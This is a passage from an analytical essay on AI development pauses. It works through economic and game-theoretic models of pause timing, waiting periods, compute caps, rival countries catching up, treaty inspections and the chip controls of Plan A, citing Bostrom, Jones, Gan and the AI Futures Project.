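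Bostrom agrees that better longevity medicine would justify longer waits, but says progress has been slow so far. AI short of superintelligence might speed up that progress, which he considers another reason to pause as late as possible. Readers also pointed out that the model contains no outcome worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. Including such outcomes would favor waiting if safety research could prevent them.

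### How much economic growth is worth

Economists usually measure the benefits of AI by what people can consume. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) examines when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. In the model, AI speeds up economic growth but adds a constant annual risk of extinction, and a planner chooses how long to run it. The best length of time depends strongly on how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer.

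To see why, let g be the growth that AI brings each year, x the annual extinction hazard, and u(c) the value of a year of life at consumption c. Running AI a little longer is worthwhile as long as

g × c × u′(c) > x × u(c).

The left side is what another year of growth adds to the value of life, and the right side is the expected loss from extinction. As people get richer, the left side usually shrinks relative to the right, because they gain less from further growth and have more to lose.

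Suppose AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent annual risk of extinction, and a year of life is currently worth six times a year's consumption.

| Value of extra consumption | How long to run AI | Consumption at the end | Probability of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling adds as much as the last | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33 percent |
| Each doubling adds half as much as the last | 4.5 years | 1.6 times today's | 4 percent |
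| Each doubling adds a quarter as much as the last | 2.4 years | 1.3 times today's | 2 percent |

In the second row, even unlimited consumption could raise the value of a year of life only from 6 to 7. The planner would therefore accept a one-time extinction risk of at most one in seven, or 14 percent, for wealth alone. If AI also doubled people's remaining lifespans, the limit would rise to 57 percent. Jones likewise finds that people can accept much more risk if AI reduces mortality. Additional years of life do not lose value the way additional consumption does, so longer lives provide most of the case for accepting a high risk.

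Houlden (2024), in a post also titled *The AI Dilemma*, extends this model to include growth from sources other than AI and a pause that leads to safety progress. Growth from other sources weakens the case for accepting a high risk, because people give up less by going without AI. In the second row of the table, an economy growing at 2 percent a year would get halfway from 6 to 7 in 35 years without AI.

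A coding error in Houlden's original analysis of the best length of a pause made the program return a local optimum. The corrected code, released in August 2025, finds that a pause is best in some cases.

The faster the value of extra consumption falls, the longer the planner should wait. Suppose the launch carries a one-time extinction risk of 20 percent, which falls by 10 percent for every year of pause, and the planner discounts the future by 3 percent a year. If each doubling of consumption adds as much value as the last and success brings a 55-fold increase, the best pause is about 8 years. If each doubling adds half as much value as the last, the best pause is 17.5 years, even if success brings unlimited consumption.

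### What customers give up

The reference scenario gives a more immediate measure of cost. Gan assumes that the monthly value of AI services grows with the square root of the compute that serves customers, adjusted for quality. Model quality rises tenfold over the takeoff period, and Gan discounts the value of later services by 3 percent a year.

The most protective policy is the year of learning followed by a repeat of the full-speed path, with all spare compute used for safety research. Customers get nothing for the first 30 months, so they lose all the value of services if we count only the first two years. Over five years they lose just 13 percent, because services keep growing and most of their value at full speed comes after the first 30 months.

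That depends on compute doubling every six months for the whole five years. If it grew 2.2-fold a year, like OpenAI's estimated stock, customers who went without service for 30 months would lose about 23 percent.

Customers' losses also depend on what the government knows about safety research. If it knows that productivity is at least the fitted value, it can meet both the cap on hazard and the 12-month limit on delay with a loss to customers of only 4.1 percent, the smallest for any policy of this kind. That policy consists of 7.5 months of safety research alone, followed by a repeat of the full-speed path. We estimate from the scenario's inputs that customers get just under 40 percent of compute during the repeat. The next table compares the two policies with a 12-month pause in which customers' share of compute stays at 45 percent, then rises to 82.5 percent after the restart.

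| Policy | Delay | Loss of five-year service value | Probability of catastrophe at the fitted productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All spare compute goes to safety | 12 months | 13 percent | 2 percent |
| Cheapest policy that keeps both promises | 7.5 months | 4.1 percent | about 8 percent |
| 12-month pause, spare compute goes to customers after the restart | 12 months | about 3.6 percent | 15 percent |

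The last policy exceeds the hazard cap near the end of the takeoff period. Compared with the policy that stays within the cap with the smallest loss to customers, it reduces their loss by only half a percentage point but leaves nearly twice the risk.

Gan reports service value and risk separately and does not assign a value to catastrophe. But a catastrophe would presumably end the services too, so we can ask whether a policy increases the expected value of services alone. At full speed, the services have a 25 percent chance of continuing. Under the most protective policy, that chance is 98 percent and customers still get 87 percent of the value, so the expected value more than triples.

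The answer may be different for people who think the risk is lower. If a lower estimate reduces all hazards in proportion, the most protective policy is expected to save more in services than it gives up when the full-speed risk is above about 13 percent. For the policy that gives up the least, the threshold is about 4 percent. Below its threshold, each policy can be justified only by the value of people's lives and of the future beyond five years.

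### Value judgments that change the best wait

The next table shows how much the best wait depends on values when the launch risk falls by 10 percent a year. The first five rows come from Bostrom's tables. The others use the same model, except for the last, which uses Binder's rule with a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year.

| What counts | Starting risk of 20 percent | Starting risk of 50 percent |
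|---|---|---|
| Every year of life of people now alive, equally | 8.1 months | 9.4 years |
| The same, with a 3 percent discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Discounting, and life twice as good after launch | None | 6.7 years |
| Discounting, and life ten times as good after launch | None | 4.1 years |
| Discounting, life twice as good, and risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |
| Only someone with 10 years left to live | None | 3.8 months |
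| Only someone with 60 years left to live | 4.0 years | 12.7 years |
| People now alive, who give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for future generations | 11 years | 20 years |
| Only the survival of humanity | 29 years | 38 years |

Discounting can favor either a later or an earlier launch. If life after launch is no better than life today, the benefit of launching is extra years in the distant future, which discounting makes less attractive. If life after launch is much better, waiting also postpones the improvement, so an impatient person may prefer to launch sooner.

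Age matters a lot, since a person with 10 years left may not survive a long wait. Sick or poor people also have less to lose from a risky launch and more to gain from a successful one. Bostrom concludes that a government giving extra weight to the worst off should accept an earlier launch.

The best wait would be longer if life beyond about 70 added little value, because superintelligence would then offer less and endanger mainly the young. Bostrom rejects this view and argues that people dislike the illness and loneliness of old age, not the additional years. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

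These waits all assume that the pause ends on time. Bostrom warns that a temporary pause could turn into a permanent ban, which would deprive people of all the benefits of superintelligence. In the reference scenario, a 12-month pause raises the chance of a good outcome from 25 to 60 percent. If a permanent ban counts as a complete loss, the pause is worthwhile as long as the chance of such a ban is below 58 percent. If the full-speed risk is only 5 percent, the same pause raises the chance of a good outcome from 95 to 98.1 percent, and a 4 percent chance of a permanent ban would make it a mistake.

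## Comparing a full pause with delays and partial slowdowns

Most of the rules proposed in 2026 would slow AI development without stopping it. They would delay a training run, make developers wait before using a new model, or limit the compute used for research. People often describe such a rule by its length in calendar time. For safety, the relevant measure is how much later dangerous models arrive, and the two figures can differ more than tenfold.

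### Why six weeks can shrink to three days

Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

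Lifland reports a much smaller figure from the AI Futures Project's simulations, in which the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. The group thinks this is slightly too low. While the run is delayed, staff can still test algorithms and refine existing models, so the run can start in January with better methods than it would have had in November.

One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would now spend the compute on later stages of training anyway. Another pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. This shift could slow development more than delaying the run does.

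In the reference scenario, a delay sets research back more at the end of the takeoff period than at the start. At the start, research with a six-week-old model is about 4 percent slower than with the newest one, so working that way for six weeks sets research back by less than two days. At the end, research with the older model is less than half as fast, and the setback over the same six weeks is more than three weeks.

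### How a waiting period becomes a longer delay

The AI Futures Project's takeoff model treats AI progress as the output of research that needs both compute and good judgment. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), which builds a variant of the model, describes two of the original's inputs. Compute grows by a fixed 180 percent a year, whether or not AI progress speeds up. Judgment is represented by "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and interpreting their results. The research taste of AI systems improves by 3 standard deviations for each year's worth of progress at the 2025 pace, so better models speed up the research that produces their successors.

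Amodei wants to limit this feedback with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, also use the AI Futures Project's model, but they estimate the delay to superintelligence. The table shows their estimates alongside those Lifland reports for two earlier milestones.

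| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to expert-level AI | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

Here, expert-level AI is the milestone that ends the takeoff period. The delay grows with each milestone because each later model takes more research with held-back models. This probably explains most of the difference between the two sets of estimates. Both sets come from the same model, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

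Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. They also rest on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model.

We can see why the delay exceeds the wait by adding a wait to the reference scenario. If researchers always use the model from ℓ months earlier, the speed of research is multiplied by

e^(−ρ[F(t) − F(t−ℓ)]),

where F is capability on a scale from 0 to 1 and ρ is ln 10, because the final model makes research ten times as fast as the first. The loss lasts for the whole takeoff period, and it grows as capability rises faster.

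In this scenario, a 14-day wait delays the end of the takeoff period by about three weeks, a 60-day wait by 2.6 months and a 90-day wait by 3.6 months. But Gan finds that delaying development by a full year requires a 21-month wait. Long waits achieve less per day because they slow development, so the model researchers must use is less far behind the newest one. Gould and Bostock estimate a similar decline, with each day of waiting delaying superintelligence by 2.6 days under the 14-day rule and 2.1 days under the 60-day rule.

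Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's current proposals would not gain the extra year or two that he says could greatly reduce the risk. They argue that research would continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Lifland would make the wait longer than 90 days but sees some value in Anthropic's 14-day version as practice.

All these estimates depend on how much research speeds up as models improve. ronbodkin splits research taste into two skills, choosing small experiments whose results will hold at large scale and judging whether a better test score reflects a real improvement. The second is harder to train because nobody can easily check the answer. The variant predicts expert-level AI in June 2027 if AI gains 3 standard deviations a year in that skill, but in February 2029 if it gains only 0.5.

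This assumption moves the date by 20 months, several times as much as a 90-day wait does. It should also change what a wait achieves, because a developer loses less by working with old models if new ones improve research less than the AI Futures Project assumes.

### Comparing rules that delay development by a year

Gan compares six rules for a single developer. Five are set to delay each level of capability by at most about 12 months, and the sixth causes no delay.

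- **Minimum shares:** at least 25 percent of compute goes to safety research and 67.3 percent to customers, leaving 7.7 percent for capability research.
- **Pause with safety research:** capability research stops for 12 months and safety research gets its compute.
- **Pause with all compute to customers:** neither capability nor safety research gets any compute for 12 months.
- **Lag on research models:** capability research may use only models that are at least 21 months old.
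- **Hazard cap:** total hazard may not exceed 0.0492 a month. When it reaches the cap, the developer slows down and moves the freed compute to safety research.
- **Minimum safety share only:** safety research gets 25 percent of compute, all of the increase coming from customers.

Gan then repeats the comparison across ten versions of the safety technology, including the reference scenario. The versions differ in how productive safety research is, whether it improves with stronger models or more compute, how much knowledge carries over, whether safety work also advances capability, and whether danger continues after takeoff. In each version, full-speed development has a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, and Gan adjusts the settings to keep the delay at 12 months.

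| Rule | Fall in the probability of catastrophe, reference scenario | Range across the ten versions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares | 58.6 points | fall of 15 to 71 points |
| Pause with safety research | 54.8 points | fall of 21 to 68 points |
| Pause with all compute to customers | 12.3 points | fall of 6 to 17 points |
| Lag on research models | 6.8 points | from a 12-point rise to a 36-point fall |
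| Hazard cap | 10.5 points | from a 24-point rise to a 74-point fall |
| Minimum safety share only | 29.1 points | fall of 7 to 44 points |

The two rules at the top give safety research much more compute early on. Under minimum shares, researchers learn 1.6 times as fast as usual for 30 months, gaining as much knowledge as they would in 49 months of normal research. Under the pause with safety research, they gain the equivalent of 38 months. When development runs at full speed, they gain only 18 months' worth.

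A minimum safety share lowers the risk by 29 points, more than twice as much as a year-long pause that sends all compute to customers, and it doesn't delay capability. How long a rule delays capability is therefore a poor guide to how much safety it provides. However, the minimum safety share reduces customers' share of compute from 45 to 25 percent.

### What happens if safety research achieves nothing

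If researchers learn nothing, minimum shares raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points and the lag raises it by 16.8 points. Both rules make the developer spend longer with each model, which adds state hazard but leaves step hazard unchanged.

The lag is worse because it slows development at a more dangerous time. Minimum shares cut capability research to less than a sixth of its usual compute, so the developer spends 2.5 times as long at the first levels of capability. By the end, the extra months of hardware growth make up for much of the cut, so the developer spends only 27 percent longer at the last levels than it would at full speed.

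The 21-month lag reverses the pattern. Capability rises slowly at first, so an old model is nearly as useful for research as a new one, and the developer spends about 35 percent longer at the first levels than it would at full speed. Near the end, the newest model could do research almost eight times as fast as the one the rule allows, so the developer spends almost four times as long at the last levels, when the most dangerous models are in use.

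A slower takeoff reduces both increases, but by different amounts. If full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months, minimum shares add 1.7 points and the lag adds 14.5.

A late slowdown is more useful when researchers learn more near the end. The lag helps most when safety research benefits from the growth in compute, lowering the risk by 36 points. It also helps more than in the reference scenario when danger continues after takeoff, because what researchers learn in the added months protects people from that danger too.

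The hazard cap raises the risk in four of the ten versions. It has no effect until hazard reaches the limit, which happens late, and it then holds the developer close to that limit for a long time. When safety research is weak, a lower hazard that lasts many more months can add up to more total risk.

If the cap stays at 0.0492 a month and research is half as productive as the fitted value, development takes 25 months longer and the risk rises by 6.6 points. If research is a quarter as productive as the fitted value, development takes 52 months longer and the risk rises by 20.1 points. As we saw when choosing a starting date, a government may be unable to meet both a risk limit and a deadline.

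These increases depend on Gan's choice to rescale the hazards so that full speed still carries a 75 percent risk when research is weaker. If the hazards stay fixed, halving research productivity raises the risk at full speed to 93.5 percent, because researchers also learn less without a rule. The cap then lowers the risk to 88.1 percent but delays development by 32.8 months.

### Capping research compute or requiring proof of safety

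The AI Futures Project favors capping the compute that developers use for AI research. Amodei would prefer that governments block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security.

One argument for compute caps is that they let regulators avoid many of the contested judgments that Lifland considers unavoidable in assessing risk. Regulators mainly have to check how developers use their chips. Gan notes that outsiders can detect large amounts of compute and tell training from serving customers, while a hazard cap requires them to assess the hazard itself.

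Compute caps also make the delay easier to predict. In Gan's model, a fixed division of compute produces the same development dates however productive safety research is, and only the risk varies. A hazard cap instead keeps monthly risk below a limit and lets the dates vary. Gan compares this to the choice in economics between regulating prices and regulating quantities, where fixing one means letting the other vary.

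The dates still depend on the model's other assumptions. Larsen and Dean's illustrative cap would delay the end of the takeoff period by about 7.5 months in the reference scenario, compared with the year they expect. In August, the AI Futures Project gave example minimum shares of 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety, which would leave only 5 percent for capability research and delay takeoff by about 15 months.

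A cap on the share of compute also loosens as hardware grows. A developer held to 7.7 percent of its compute starts with less than a sixth of its usual research compute, but after 16 months it has as much as it had before the rule. It could get there sooner by buying more chips. Better algorithms would help too, and Kaplan thinks they have recently mattered more than compute. Regulators would also have to stop developers from passing off capability research as safety research.

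Amodei's approach targets danger more directly, since it would stop a developer with a dangerous model but let one with good safeguards continue. He would support these decisions with mandatory testing, evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees, and a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary rulings. Lifland supports the testing and the evaluators, and agrees that governments should be able to block models, since the alternative is to trust companies to judge their own work in the public interest.

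Gan's results appear at first to favor the AI Futures Project. Minimum shares lower the risk in all ten versions of the safety technology, and the hazard cap does better than minimum shares in only two, one where stronger models make safety research more productive and one where safety research benefits from growing compute. Late research is most valuable in those two cases.

The comparison assumes that a developer changes nothing until it reaches the limit. Gan notes that a developer could instead meet the cap by adding safety compute. A developer that expected to have to prove its next model was safe would have a reason to add that compute early, and the result might look more like minimum shares. The simulation also leaves out developers that decide not to build the next model after a bad test result.

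The government could combine the two approaches by using a cap to slow research while evaluators improve their tests, then relying more on the tests as they become more accurate.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

The adaptive speed limit from *Technology Speed Limits*, discussed earlier as a way to lift limits in stages, also combines a firm limit with new evidence. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful, but nobody knows which at first. A company learns more by expanding the technology and by waiting, but it cannot reverse an expansion. It also gains more than society if the technology succeeds, or suffers less if it does harm, so it is more willing to take risks than society would be.

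The regulator may know less than the company. At each date, it uses only its own information to work out how far it would expand the technology if it were in control, and it forbids the company to go further. The limit rises after good news and stays the same after bad news.

This rule protects the regulator against information the company may be hiding. If the company knows nothing the regulator doesn't, no rule can do better than the regulator's own plan. A company that knows more may choose to stay below the limit. Because the company is more eager to expand than society is, evidence that makes it hold back is also a good reason for society to hold back. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator therefore does at least as well under this rule as it would by controlling the technology itself.

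The proof also covers taxes, so taxing companies' expansion cannot improve the worst case. Some taxes could match the speed limit at first, but the regulator would later have a reason to change them.

Amodei's waiting period has some of this flexibility because an agency could lengthen it. A fixed share of compute has none unless regulators revise it as they learn. But a flexible rule requires informative tests. If the regulator learns nothing new from them, its adaptive limit becomes a fixed timetable. The AI Futures Project's doubts about risk assessment also apply here.

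Koh and Sanguanmoo don't say how fast AI should develop, where the limits should be, who should set them or how to enforce them. With hindsight, they consider the 2023 call for a pause premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. Their result concerns one company under one regulator, so we can't use it to decide what to do if a foreign rival ignores the limit.

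### What to check when a rule "buys" months

When a delay starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that developers send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each checkpoint (a saved version of a model), then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a fixed number of days has passed. The delay could also be counted from an earlier checkpoint that is similar enough to the final one, but then part of it would pass while training continued.

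AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wants developers to wait before using a new model in research, with the waiting period starting only when they release the model to the public. Patel reasons that using a model to build its successor is riskier than letting customers use it, so a developer should take the smaller risk first. If a company releases a model 60 days after finishing it, a 60-day wait would keep the model out of research for a total of 120 days.

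We also need to know which models the rule covers. Amodei's wait applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities", while Lifland's estimate assumes a wait for every improvement. A developer could avoid a loosely written rule by upgrading its research model in many small steps. To prevent this, annawang would compare each checkpoint with the last model that completed its wait, so that small improvements eventually add up to one large enough to require a new wait.

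The effect of a delay also depends on what work continues during it. annawang's proposal would let developers keep training the next checkpoint while they wait. Blocking that training too would delay development more, but better algorithms would build up unused, and developers would have a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing.

Anyone claiming a delay should also state where along the path they measured it. Gan's 12 months is the longest delay at any level of capability. Under minimum shares, the longest delay comes at the end of the takeoff period. Under the pause with safety research, it comes right after the restart. The developer then catches up and finishes takeoff only 5.6 months late. The probability of catastrophe is 20 percent with the pause and 16 percent with minimum shares, which is closer than the finishing dates alone would suggest, since by that measure the pause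 achieved less than half as much.

How much safer a delay makes AI depends on the productivity of safety research as well as the number of months gained. Suppose a 60-day waiting period gives safety researchers 3.5 more months before expert-level AI arrives, and they continue at their usual pace. What they learn in that time lowers the final model's hazard by 26 percent at the fitted productivity, but by only 6 percent at a fifth of that productivity. In both cases, people also spend more time exposed to the late models, because the waiting period slows development most at that stage.

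## Adding rivals who may not stop

The calculations so far follow a single leading developer. If a government pauses its own developers while a rival abroad keeps working, they may lose their lead. The Center for American Progress quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying in September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Whether he is right depends on catch-up time, the number of months the rival would need to match a paused leader.

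### How long a leader can stand still

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a second country to the reference scenario. This follower is six months behind the leader. It advances by doing its own research and by learning from the leader, for instance by reading published work or studying the leader's products.

Let G be the gap in capability, a the capability that the follower gains each month from its own research, and δ the share of the gap that it closes each month by learning from the leader. If the leader halts, the gap shrinks by a + δG a month. The second part fades as the gap closes, because the follower has less and less left to learn. After t months the gap is

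(G + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ,

and it reaches zero after

T* = ln(1 + δG/a)/δ.

Suppose the follower was keeping pace six months behind the leader before the halt and needs 12 months to catch up after it begins. Then δG must be about 3.9 times a, so the follower was getting about 80 percent of its progress from the leader. In the first six months of the halt, it closes 69 percent of the gap. The other 31 percent takes another six months, because by then the follower depends mostly on its own research.

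The 12-month figure is an input. The AI Futures Project proposed a lead of 4 to 8 months and a catch-up time of about a year, and Gan worked backward from these figures to the 80 percent. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the US paused alone, it would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. The formula gives the same answer for a six-month lead if the follower learns nothing from the leader.

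A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead for good if it advances at least as fast as the follower can through its own research. In the full model, where growing compute and better AI speed up progress in both countries, this takes only about 0.9 percent of the leader's compute. But the gap still narrows, so the leader would have less time to react if it later had to stop.

A government can also lengthen the catch-up time. Better security that halved the follower's learning from the leader would raise it from 12 to 14.9 months. Export controls that cut the follower's own research speed by a quarter would raise it to 13.5 months. Gan does not estimate what either measure would cost.

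### What a racing rival does to the risk

With two countries, a catastrophe can start in either one. Gan assumes that the follower gains safety knowledge half as fast as the leader does at full speed, and that the danger ends for both when the first country completes the takeoff period. The second assumption could hold if that country used its AI to stop the other's program.

Under these assumptions, the probability of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race. It falls to 29 percent if the leader alone pauses for 12 months and moves its capability compute to safety research, and to 27 percent if the follower pauses too. The follower's cooperation therefore adds little to a one-year pause. Cooperation mainly helps by allowing a longer pause, since a leader that pauses alone for more than 12 months loses its lead. A 24-month joint pause lowers the probability to 7 percent.

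That last figure becomes 79 percent if the first arrival doesn't end the danger from the other side. In that case, the follower still builds its own most dangerous models, with much less safety knowledge than the leader had. The next table shows how much this assumption matters for rules that the leader adopts alone. The two middle columns split the first probability by where the catastrophe starts, and some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

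| Leader's rule while the follower races | Probability of catastrophe | From the leader | From the follower | Probability if both countries finish takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 percent | 67 | 13 | 99 percent |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29 percent | 19 | 10 | 94 percent |
| Minimum shares, with 5 percent for capability research | 41 percent | 11 | 31 | 86 percent |
| Minimum safety share only | 57 percent | 41 | 16 | 99 percent |
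| 12-month pause, all compute to customers | 71 percent | 53 | 18 | 96 percent |
| Lag on research models | 87 percent | 51 | 36 | 97 percent |
| Hazard cap | 97 percent | 49 | 47 | 99 percent |

The hazard cap and the lag lower the leader's own risk in the reference scenario, but they raise global risk when the follower races. Both slow the leader late in the takeoff period, so the follower nearly catches up at a high level of capability, and two countries run very dangerous models at the same time.

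With a single developer, minimum shares did slightly better than a pause with safety research. They do worse here because they lengthen the takeoff period and give the follower time to reach dangerous levels.

A leader can reduce the follower's danger without an agreement by sharing its safety research. Suppose the leader pauses alone for 12 months and both countries finish takeoff. If the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress in addition to its own, the probability falls from 94 to 47 percent.

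### How accumulated chips weaken an agreement

During a joint pause, the gap between the two countries stays the same while both keep adding compute. The later the follower secretly resumes research, the more chips it has to close that gap. In Gan's scenario, catching up takes 12 months if the secret program starts when the pause begins, 8.6 months if it starts one year in, and 5.7 months if it starts two years in.

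The leader therefore has less and less time to discover the program and respond. A ten-month delay in detection would be acceptable at the start of the pause, but a year later the follower would overtake the leader before those ten months had passed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies a related problem, companies' use of models that they have not released. It finds that the longer such models stay hidden, the larger the lead a company can build before its rival responds, and the more attractive it is to break an agreement.

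Gan uses a game between the two countries to work out when the shrinking response time would end their cooperation. Each country values survival at 1 and control over the future at another 4. If both pause or both race, each expects half of the control, while a country that advances alone gets all of it. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

| What happens | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff to a country |
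|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 10 percent | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 |
| It advances and the other waits | 20 percent | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 |
| Both advance | 40 percent | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 |
| It waits and the other advances | 20 percent | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. If the other pauses, advancing yields 3.2 instead of 2.5, and if the other advances, it yields 1.0 instead of 0.6. Both therefore advance and get 1.0 each, although each would get 2.5 if both paused.

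Now suppose they pay for inspections that uncover a secret program at a rate of m a month. If inspectors find the program before it catches up, the other country restarts its own development and both get 1.0. The threat to restart is believable because waiting would give that country only 0.6.

If q is the chance that inspectors find the program in time, cheating yields 3.2(1 − q) + 1.0q on average. q has to be at least 32 percent for this to be no more than 2.5. If inspectors have w months to find the program, q is 1 − e^(−mw), so m × w has to be at least 0.383.

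Inspections cost each country 27m. Neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from a joint pause compared with a race, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.056 a month. The countries therefore need at least

0.383/0.0556 = 6.9 months

to catch a cheater. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months in month 18.9 of the pause. After that, inspections good enough to deter cheating cost more than the agreement is worth to either country. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, this happens in month 10.9.

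These dates illustrate a mechanism and do not predict how long a treaty would last. Gan invented the values of survival and control, the three chances of catastrophe, the costs of developing and pausing, and the price of inspections. Gan also assumes that a secret program by the leader would take 12 months to discover. The falling catch-up times come from the takeoff model, which depends on the judgments about the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time.

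The game also sets a low standard for deterrence. A country that cheats anyway succeeds 68 percent of the time. Lowering that chance to 10 percent would require about 0.19 findings a month at the start of the pause, more than three times what the countries are willing to pay for. Even when cooperation is possible, both countries may race because each expects the other to.

### Whether cheating pays

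Gan treats overtaking the paused leader as a decisive victory, but the takeoff model does not support this by itself. A follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause overtakes the leader, then loses its main source of progress because it has nobody ahead to learn from. The leader restarts on schedule and still completes the takeoff period first, in month 39.6. Cheating therefore helps the follower only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, perhaps because it gives a country a military advantage.

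The chances of catastrophe are also much lower in the game than in the reference scenario, where a race carries an 80 percent risk. At that risk, a leader that discovers a secret program would rather keep waiting than restart, so inspections deter nobody. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race is safe enough to make the leader's threat to restart believable. At the baseline price of inspections, the agreement then works until month 10.4. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent, the countries gain too little from cooperating, and the agreement fails almost at once.

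In other models, countries may not be tempted to cheat. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that if the loser's AI can also cause a catastrophe, pausing may be each country's best choice whatever the other does. In Gan's game, if a lone secret program carried more than a 34 percent risk of catastrophe, instead of 20 percent, neither country would want to cheat on a partner that was pausing. Each would still race if it expected the other to, unless the risk from a race also exceeded about 58 percent.

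Countries may also judge the risk differently. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes four situations, including one where both countries pause out of self-interest and one where both race because each fears the other taking the lead. In a third, the country ahead pauses because it fears a catastrophe, while the one behind races to close the gap. Evidence that convinces both governments of the danger could therefore help bring about an agreement as much as better inspections would.

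### What lengthens or shortens an agreement

The next table changes one assumption at a time in the game with the original payoffs and a planned pause of 36 months.

| Change | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never supportable |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
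| The leader expects 55 percent of control after a race | 10.8 |
| Time to catch the leader cheating also shrinks | 12.4 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never supportable |

Month 31.8 is as late as the game can go, because after that the planned restart comes before a secret program could catch up.

Shared safety research makes a joint pause safer. Gan calculates that a 36-month joint pause carries about a third less risk if the follower does as much safety research as the leader. In the game, this reduction lowers the risk of a joint pause from 10 to 6.8 percent and raises its value to each country from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting and the countries will pay more for inspections, so they need only 5.4 months to catch a cheater. Inspectors would also have to check that the safety research takes place, but the agreement still lasts longer than 18.9 months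 if the extra checks raise the price of inspections by less than 27 percent.

The result for equal compute is more worrying, because Gan's main example has a very weak follower. The follower's own research proceeds only as fast as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would allow, and the rest of its progress comes from learning from the leader. A follower with more compute slows down less when it closes the gap.

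Under Gan's formula for a follower that relies entirely on its own research, a country that is six months behind with a quarter of the leader's compute catches up in 8 months, so cooperation lasts only about 3 months. With equal compute, it catches up in 4.4 months, and the agreement cannot start at the baseline price of inspections. At half that price, the agreement can start but lasts only about 5 months.

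If the two countries also have equally capable models, any secret progress immediately puts the cheater ahead. How long an agreement lasts then depends on how large a lead is needed to decide the contest. Cooperation lasts until month 12.4 if the lead must equal the progress a full-speed developer makes in its first 12 months, but it never starts if six months' worth is enough.

### Plan A and its five-year pause

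The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, under which the US and China would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They would make a deal in 2029, pause development in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Before the pause, development would continue at a limited pace. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan calls for a "verified slowdown" in which several companies in several countries advance slowly.

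Plan A depends on controlling chips. Most of them are in data centers too large to hide, and chip companies' customer records should show where many of the others went. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. The governments would then move these chips to licensed data centers that the other side's auditors could inspect. The technology to monitor what the chips are doing would take another year or two to develop.

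In Gan's game, cooperation lasts for less than a third of a five-year pause at the baseline price of inspections. We estimate from the scenario's inputs that halving the price would extend cooperation to about month 37. It would last until the planned restart only if inspections cost about a sixth of the baseline price and the leader could restart immediately. The comparison with Plan A is rough because Gan's pause comes at the start of the takeoff period and Plan A's comes at the end. In both cases, though, a secret program speeds up if compute keeps growing.

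Plan A could slow this process by keeping new chips out of secret programs. Suppose all of the missing 1.5 percent ended up in one program. In Gan's model, research speed grows with the square root of compute, so the program would do research about 12 percent as fast as it would with the world's entire stock. This is close to the speed of Gan's follower, which by itself does research 13 percent as fast as the leader. Inspectors could not ignore such a program, but without new chips its hardware would not improve during the pause.

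A country could also break the deal openly by taking over the licensed data centers on its own territory. It would gain all the chips accumulated there, but the other side would find out at once. Plan A aims to make this less attractive by placing each side's newest computers where the other can reach them. A government could then respond to a takeover by disabling those computers instead of racing. This would be useful when a race is so dangerous that a threat to restart isn't believable.

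### Limits on chips and algorithms

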